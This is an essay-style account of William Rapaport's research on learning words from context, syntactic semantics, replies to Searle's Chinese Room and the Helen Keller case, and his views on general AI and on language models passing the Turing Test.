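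Two of Rapaport's other doctoral students extended the research beyond stories. Rohini Srihari (1991) worked on a program that used the caption of a newspaper photograph to identify who was in the picture and roughly where, and then label the faces. Albert Goldfain, who also wrote about SNePS with Shapiro and Rapaport, completed a dissertation in 2008 on early mathematical thinking.

### Learning a word from its context

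Karen Ehrlich, another of Rapaport's doctoral students, worked with him on a program that would learn unknown words in a story from their context, as a reader without a dictionary might. She finished her dissertation on the subject in 1994.

In their theory, a word's meaning for a particular reader is its place in the network of everything that reader knows. No two readers have the same network, so the program also has to pick out the parts that would belong in a dictionary. Ehrlich and Rapaport claim that a reader can work out a meaning from context and revise it each time the word appears. With enough examples, the meaning comes close to a dictionary definition and stops changing much, although a new sentence can always change it again.

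Matthew Sweeney, one of Rapaport's master's students, worked on the word "estuary" in 2004. A reader might first meet the word in a sentence about herons feeding in an estuary. If she knows that herons feed in shallow water, she can infer that an estuary has shallow water, though it might still be a pond. A later sentence about the tide coming up the estuary rules out most ponds. If she then reads that a river widens into its estuary before it reaches the sea, she can define the word as something like "the tidal mouth of a river". At each step she combines the sentence with something she already knew.

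From 2001 to 2003 the National Science Foundation gave Rapaport $200,000 to develop the theory and turn it into a way of teaching. His main partner was Michael Kibby, who worked on the teaching of reading. Rapaport and Kibby complained that the published advice to pupils amounted to "guess". A program cannot follow that instruction, so its programmers have to spell out what to look for and what to infer from it. Rapaport and Kibby proposed to teach those steps to middle-school pupils and undergraduates reading science texts, and to use case studies of the students to improve the program. Karen Wieland completed a related dissertation in Buffalo's education school in 2008, with Rapaport on her committee.

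Some reading researchers had argued that context is often unhelpful for learning what a word means and can mislead, among them Isabel Beck, Margaret McKeown and Ellen McCaslin in 1983, and Elinore Schatz and Scott Baldwin in 1986. For example, someone who knows "estuary" only from "They were glad to leave the estuary behind" might think it means a prison.

Rapaport answered in a 2005 paper that these objections depend on assumptions about what context is and what a reader should get from it. He took a word's context to be the whole text as the reader has understood it, combined with what the reader already knew and corrected where the two conflict. He also held that the reader is looking for a meaning that makes sense of the passage, which need not be the dictionary definition. One unhelpful sentence is therefore not a serious problem, because the reader can wait for the next one.

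This is a good defence of the theory, since the program was never supposed to get a word right from a single sentence, but a weaker defence of the teaching method. If so much of the context is what readers already know, the pupils who know least will have the least to work with, and they most need new words. Classroom tests are needed to find out whether lessons in the method help them, because a better definition of context cannot show this.

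## The argument that computers can understand language, and his views on AI

Rapaport has been writing replies to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room Argument since 1985. In 1980 Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Following the rules, the man matches the characters by their shapes and passes out other characters. Chinese speakers take these for sensible answers, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer does only what the man does.

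In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025), Rapaport finds two arguments in Searle's Chinese Room. The first is that thinking is biological and programs are not. Searle held that only something with the same causal powers as a brain could have intentionality, and Rapaport complained in 1985 that Searle did not specify what those powers are. The second is that programs have only syntax, thinking needs semantics, and syntax is not enough for semantics. Rapaport's theory, which he calls syntactic semantics, is that syntax is enough. Searle once asked whether anyone would say "straight out" that formal symbols are really the same as meanings, and Rapaport answered "Yes" in a 1995 paper.

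### Where understanding stops

Rapaport developed the theory in papers from 1986 to 2000. He also wrote a book about it, *Understanding Understanding*, which Buffalo issued as a technical report in 1996 but which never came out as a book. His argument has five steps:

1. To understand one domain is to match it with another that one already understands. An English speaker learning French understands "chien" by matching it with "dog".
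2. She must also understand the second domain. She understands "dog" by matching it with her idea of dogs.
3. This cannot go on forever, so there must be some domain that she understands without matching it with another.
4. She can understand that last domain only in terms of itself, through the relations among its parts. Relations among the parts of one domain are syntax.
5. All understanding therefore rests on syntax, and anything that can manipulate symbols in a suitable way, human or computer, can understand language.

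The fourth step is the hardest to accept, because the chain might end in something other than relations among parts, such as the sight of a dog or a history of dealing with dogs. Rapaport answers that seeing a dog puts something in the mind, and the mind can work only with what is in it. He had already said this of Cassie, the agent in SNePS, and he says his work with Shapiro's group enabled him to answer Searle. In a 2000 paper he argued that explaining how a person understands words doesn't require an outsider's view of how those words relate to the world. Someone who thinks that understanding "dog" partly consists in a connection with real dogs will reject this, and the regress argument gives them no new reason to accept it.

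In "Semantics as Syntax" (2017), Rapaport put the theory in terms of sets. Take a set S of two words and a set T of their meanings:

- S = {"dog", "cat"}
- T = {the idea of a dog, the idea of a cat}

The syntax of S consists of the properties of its members and the relations among them, for example that "dog" and "cat" have the same number of letters. Its semantics consists of relations between S and T, for example that "dog" means the idea of a dog. Now join the two sets:

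- U = {"dog", "cat", the idea of a dog, the idea of a cat}

The word and the idea are both members of U, so the relation between them is now within one set and is therefore syntax by the same definition.

The result follows trivially from the definitions. It would hold even if T contained real dogs and cats, which a computer does not contain. The important question is whether a system can contain the meanings as well as the words. Rapaport (2018), in *Comments on Bringsjord's "Logicist Remarks"*, offers the brain as a real example of such a system. Within a single network, some neuron firings represent things in the world, and others represent the concepts and language that people use to understand those things.

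### Helen Keller

Rapaport found another real case in Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. In her autobiography Keller describes how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. Keller could already spell words with her fingers, but she did not know that they were words. At the pump she realised that everything has a name.

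In a 2006 paper Rapaport argued that Helen Keller had grown up in a sort of Chinese Room and had used syntactic semantics to get out. He used SNePS to analyse her discovery that things have names, which in his account let her sort what was already in her mind into words, objects and the naming relation between them. The case fits the theory well, because the spelled word and the water both reached her as sensations in her hands. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a similar theory of naming, but held that only humans can name things. Rapaport suggested that computers can too, and perhaps other primates.

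### Objections and replies

Searle objects to the fifth step. He would say that a system still has only symbols, however many relations it has among them. Rapaport agrees that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but he compares the man to a computer's processor, which carries out any program in the same way. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole process of carrying out the rules. Rapaport once had an experience like the man's. He had to teach students to use a spreadsheet, which he had never done, and his assistant told him what to enter in each cell. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding two numbers.

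Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Rapaport's reply does show that one cannot conclude that the whole system lacks understanding just because whoever follows the rules does not understand. To show that the whole system does understand, he also needs the argument from regress.

Bringsjord, Rapaport's opponent in the planned debate book, objected in 2018 that joining the two sets "does nothing beyond communicating the faith" of people who already think minds are computational. Rapaport replied that it also shows that a single system, working syntactically, produces the feeling of understanding. But Searle could agree that the brain is a single system and still say that it understands because of what neurons are and do. The example of the brain cannot settle whether the relations alone would be enough for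 understanding.

In "Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room" (2011), Jason Ford criticised Rapaport's use of Keller's case. Ford argued that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by "syntax" and "semantics", and that the man in the room cannot connect the Chinese characters with his own experiences and memories. This challenges the fourth step of Rapaport's argument, which treats experiences as more items for syntax to relate. Rapaport replied in "Yes, She Was!" that Ford had misunderstood the theory. It counts the feel of water as one more item in Keller's mind, so connecting it with a word is syntax. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it weakens the comparison with Searle's room. Keller could feel the water, whereas the rule book relates Chinese characters only to other Chinese characters. Her case is better evidence that a computer with senses could learn a language than that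 the room already understands one.

Cem Bozşahin argued in 2018 that computers are not "syntax all the way down", which challenges the claim in the third and fourth steps that understanding ultimately rests on syntax alone. Rapaport replied in 2019 with "Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down". In 2015 he had discussed an example from Michael Rescorla, in which two machines follow the same program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but one uses base 10 and the other base 13. Given "115" and "20", the program produces "5". This is correct in base 10, but in base 13 the numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The relations among the numerals therefore do not settle which numbers they stand for. Rapaport left open in 2015 whether the machines were doing different things. On his theory, syntax alone explains how each machine works, and in 2020 he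 added that a machine need not understand what it does. These points are enough to defend his claim about computers, but they do not show that syntax gives the numerals their meaning.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to any theory on which a word's meaning depends on its place in a whole system, as Rapaport says it does on his. They argue that no two people have the same system of beliefs, so no two people would mean the same thing by a word, and nobody could understand anybody else. If this is right, the relations in the fourth step cannot be what people share when they communicate. Rapaport answered in 2003 that people negotiate. Suppose an American and an English woman talk about "football" until one of them mentions a goalkeeper. They notice the mismatch, explain themselves and carry on. This is a good account of how people get by without identical meanings, which is all the theory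 needs. Fodor and Lepore could still ask how the two understand each other's explanations, which are also made of words. Rapaport has to say that the speakers' meanings are similar enough to start with, and it is hard to say what makes places in two different networks similar.

### Cognition as something to compute

Rapaport's version of computationalism, which he set out in 1998 and again in 2012, is that cognition is computable, whether or not the brain computes it. The term often refers instead to the view that the brain is a kind of computer. Rapaport can therefore treat whether the brain is a computer as an open empirical question, while Searle considered the question meaningless.

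An obvious objection is that computing something is not the same as doing it. A program can compute a storm's path without producing any rain. Rapaport (2022) replies in *Will AI Succeed?* that some simulations are the real thing. A program that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music, and he thinks the same is true of cognition. The example shows that such cases exist, but he and Searle disagree about whether understanding is one of them.

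Rapaport also bases his definition of AI on this view of cognition. He calls AI "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that investigates how much of cognition is computable. He defended the definition in a 2020 exchange with Pei Wang and uses it in his textbook, *Philosophy of Computer Science*.

The textbook grew out of his 2004 course on the subject. In *Philosophy of Computer Science: An Introductory Course*, Rapaport (2005) recalls that Shapiro urged him to develop philosophy courses for computing students and that he resisted, partly because he doubted enough students would come. Just under fifty enrolled. In one eighty-minute class, they read as much as they could, line by line, of the 1936 paper in which Alan Turing worked out what it is to compute something. Students later told Rapaport that this was one of the highlights of the course. The course also asked whether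 people should trust decisions made by computers and whether they should build intelligent ones.

No existing textbook covered Rapaport's topics, so he turned his lecture notes into one. On PhilPeople, Wiley-Blackwell describes the book as being for students of philosophy or computer science and for complete beginners. While writing it, Rapaport said that raising questions matters more in a philosophy textbook than answering them, and he left several of his own questions open.

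### Is general AI possible, and is it dangerous?

Rapaport concludes that there is no known logical reason why AI should fail to match human intelligence. He argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and nobody has produced a generally accepted one. Such proofs do exist for other problems. For example, Turing's work led to a proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport does not say that AI will succeed, and he discusses consciousness and mathematical intuition as possible obstacles.

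In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general AI is impossible because the human brain is a complex system and nobody can model such a system perfectly. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes general AI to be one system that can do most or all of the tasks that separate programs now do, in a coordinated way, and so be as intelligent as a human. He makes a strong reply to the claim of impossibility. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that current mathematics cannot produce a perfect model, that someone may invent better mathematics, and that an intelligent machine may not need to be a perfect model of a brain.

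In 2024 he allowed that they might have shown the narrower claim that statistical deep learning, the method behind today's language models, will not produce general AI by itself. The evidence since then has gone against even that claim but has not settled the question. In late 2026, systems built on deep learning work as agents, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Many of them also use ordinary software as a tool, so it is not clear that this counts as deep learning "by itself".

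Rapaport has written less about whether general AI would be dangerous. "Can't We Just Talk?" (2012), a two-page commentary, replies to Itamar Arel's argument that a general AI driven by rewards would inevitably endanger humanity. Rapaport doubted that the danger was inevitable, because such an AI could reason and use language, and people could negotiate with it as they do with one another. This works as an objection to inevitability, since he only has to show that the danger could be avoided. It isn't very reassuring, though, because people who speak the same language still fight wars, and negotiation works best when each side has something the other needs.

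Rapaport had drafted his half of the debate book with Bringsjord by June 2022, and in January 2026 he was still citing it as a chapter in progress. The book does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. The two have argued for decades. In 1998 Rapaport claimed, against Bringsjord, that machines able to pass the Turing Test would inevitably be persons. They also disagree about computing. Bringsjord considers it only a part of logic, while Rapaport prefers to think of it as the study of procedures, though he regards the two descriptions as equivalent.

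### Language models and the Turing Test

In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, scores dropped sharply without that instruction.

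Rapaport's 2025 essay starts from three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think, current language models pass it, and these models only put words together by probability and do not think. In a version rewritten in January, *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), he answers by distinguishing two kinds of judge. "Credulous" judges, who include most of the public, chat with a model and treat it as intelligent. "Incredulous" judges are experts who probe for particular abilities, and he thinks that models fail their tests. Rapaport thanks two anonymous referees in the essay, but neither version seems to have been published in a journal.

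He compares the test to a television cooking contest, in which the judges choose the chef they prefer and there is no independent measure of who is best. He also rejects the argument that a model cannot be intelligent because it only predicts the next word. One could equally say that he is only firing neurons when he writes an essay, but he is doing both.

The 2026 version lists eighteen things that intelligence requires, though Rapaport allows that a system need not have them all. He wrote that models only react and could not make plans of their own and carry them out. Models now do this in long programming tasks, so that part of the list is out of date. He had warned that this might happen, since models were improving almost daily. Other items, such as caring about truth and being aware of what one is saying, are harder to test.

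His main practical worry is that people trust the output of models. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged him with another David Alan Grier, a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport considers such misplaced trust a more pressing problem than the dangers of general AI, and advises readers to be as critical of a model as they should be of a person. His April 2025 interview for *In the Midst of Philosophy* covered some of the same subjects, including Landgrebe and Smith's book and whether a model can explain its own answers. He also brought up "The Feeling of Power", Isaac Asimov's story about a future in which people have forgotten how to do arithmetic because computers do it for them.

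Language models only relate symbols to one another, but in the 2025 essay Rapaport says they do not yet have the right kind of syntax to understand language. They record which words occur near which others, but they have internal items only for words, whereas Keller at the pump also had one for the thing the word named. He adds that a model trained on images and sounds as well as text could acquire such items. The leading models of late 2026 take in images, so on his theory they may already have part of what he thought was missing.

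He uses the same point against Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that listens in on messages passing through an underwater cable but never sees what they are about. Rapaport replies that the octopus might understand if it could see. He also says their claim is false, because readers learn new words from context alone. This second reply is weaker because those readers already understand most of the words around the new one, whereas the octopus starts with none.

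Rapaport's essays on language models do not fit easily with syntactic semantics, his older theory of what has to happen inside a system that understands language. He now says that judges should go by a system's output and that its inner workings are irrelevant to the verdict. He tries to reconcile the two positions by saying that the inner workings matter only if the output falls short, in which case they show what to add. He expects that this may be the kind of explicit, rule-based reasoning he and Shapiro worked on. But if a model with no such inner structure passed every test, he would have to call it intelligent, even though his own theory would give him a reason to doubt that it understood language.

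In *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík goes further than Rapaport and concludes that language models really do understand. He briefly cites Rapaport as someone who tried to show that syntax is enough for semantics, but he argues in the opposite direction. Rapaport turns meaning into a kind of syntax, whereas Havlík finds a little meaning in syntax itself, because a machine has to identify a symbol before it can apply a rule to it. This seems too low a standard for meaning, since a vending machine also has to identify a coin before it can give change.
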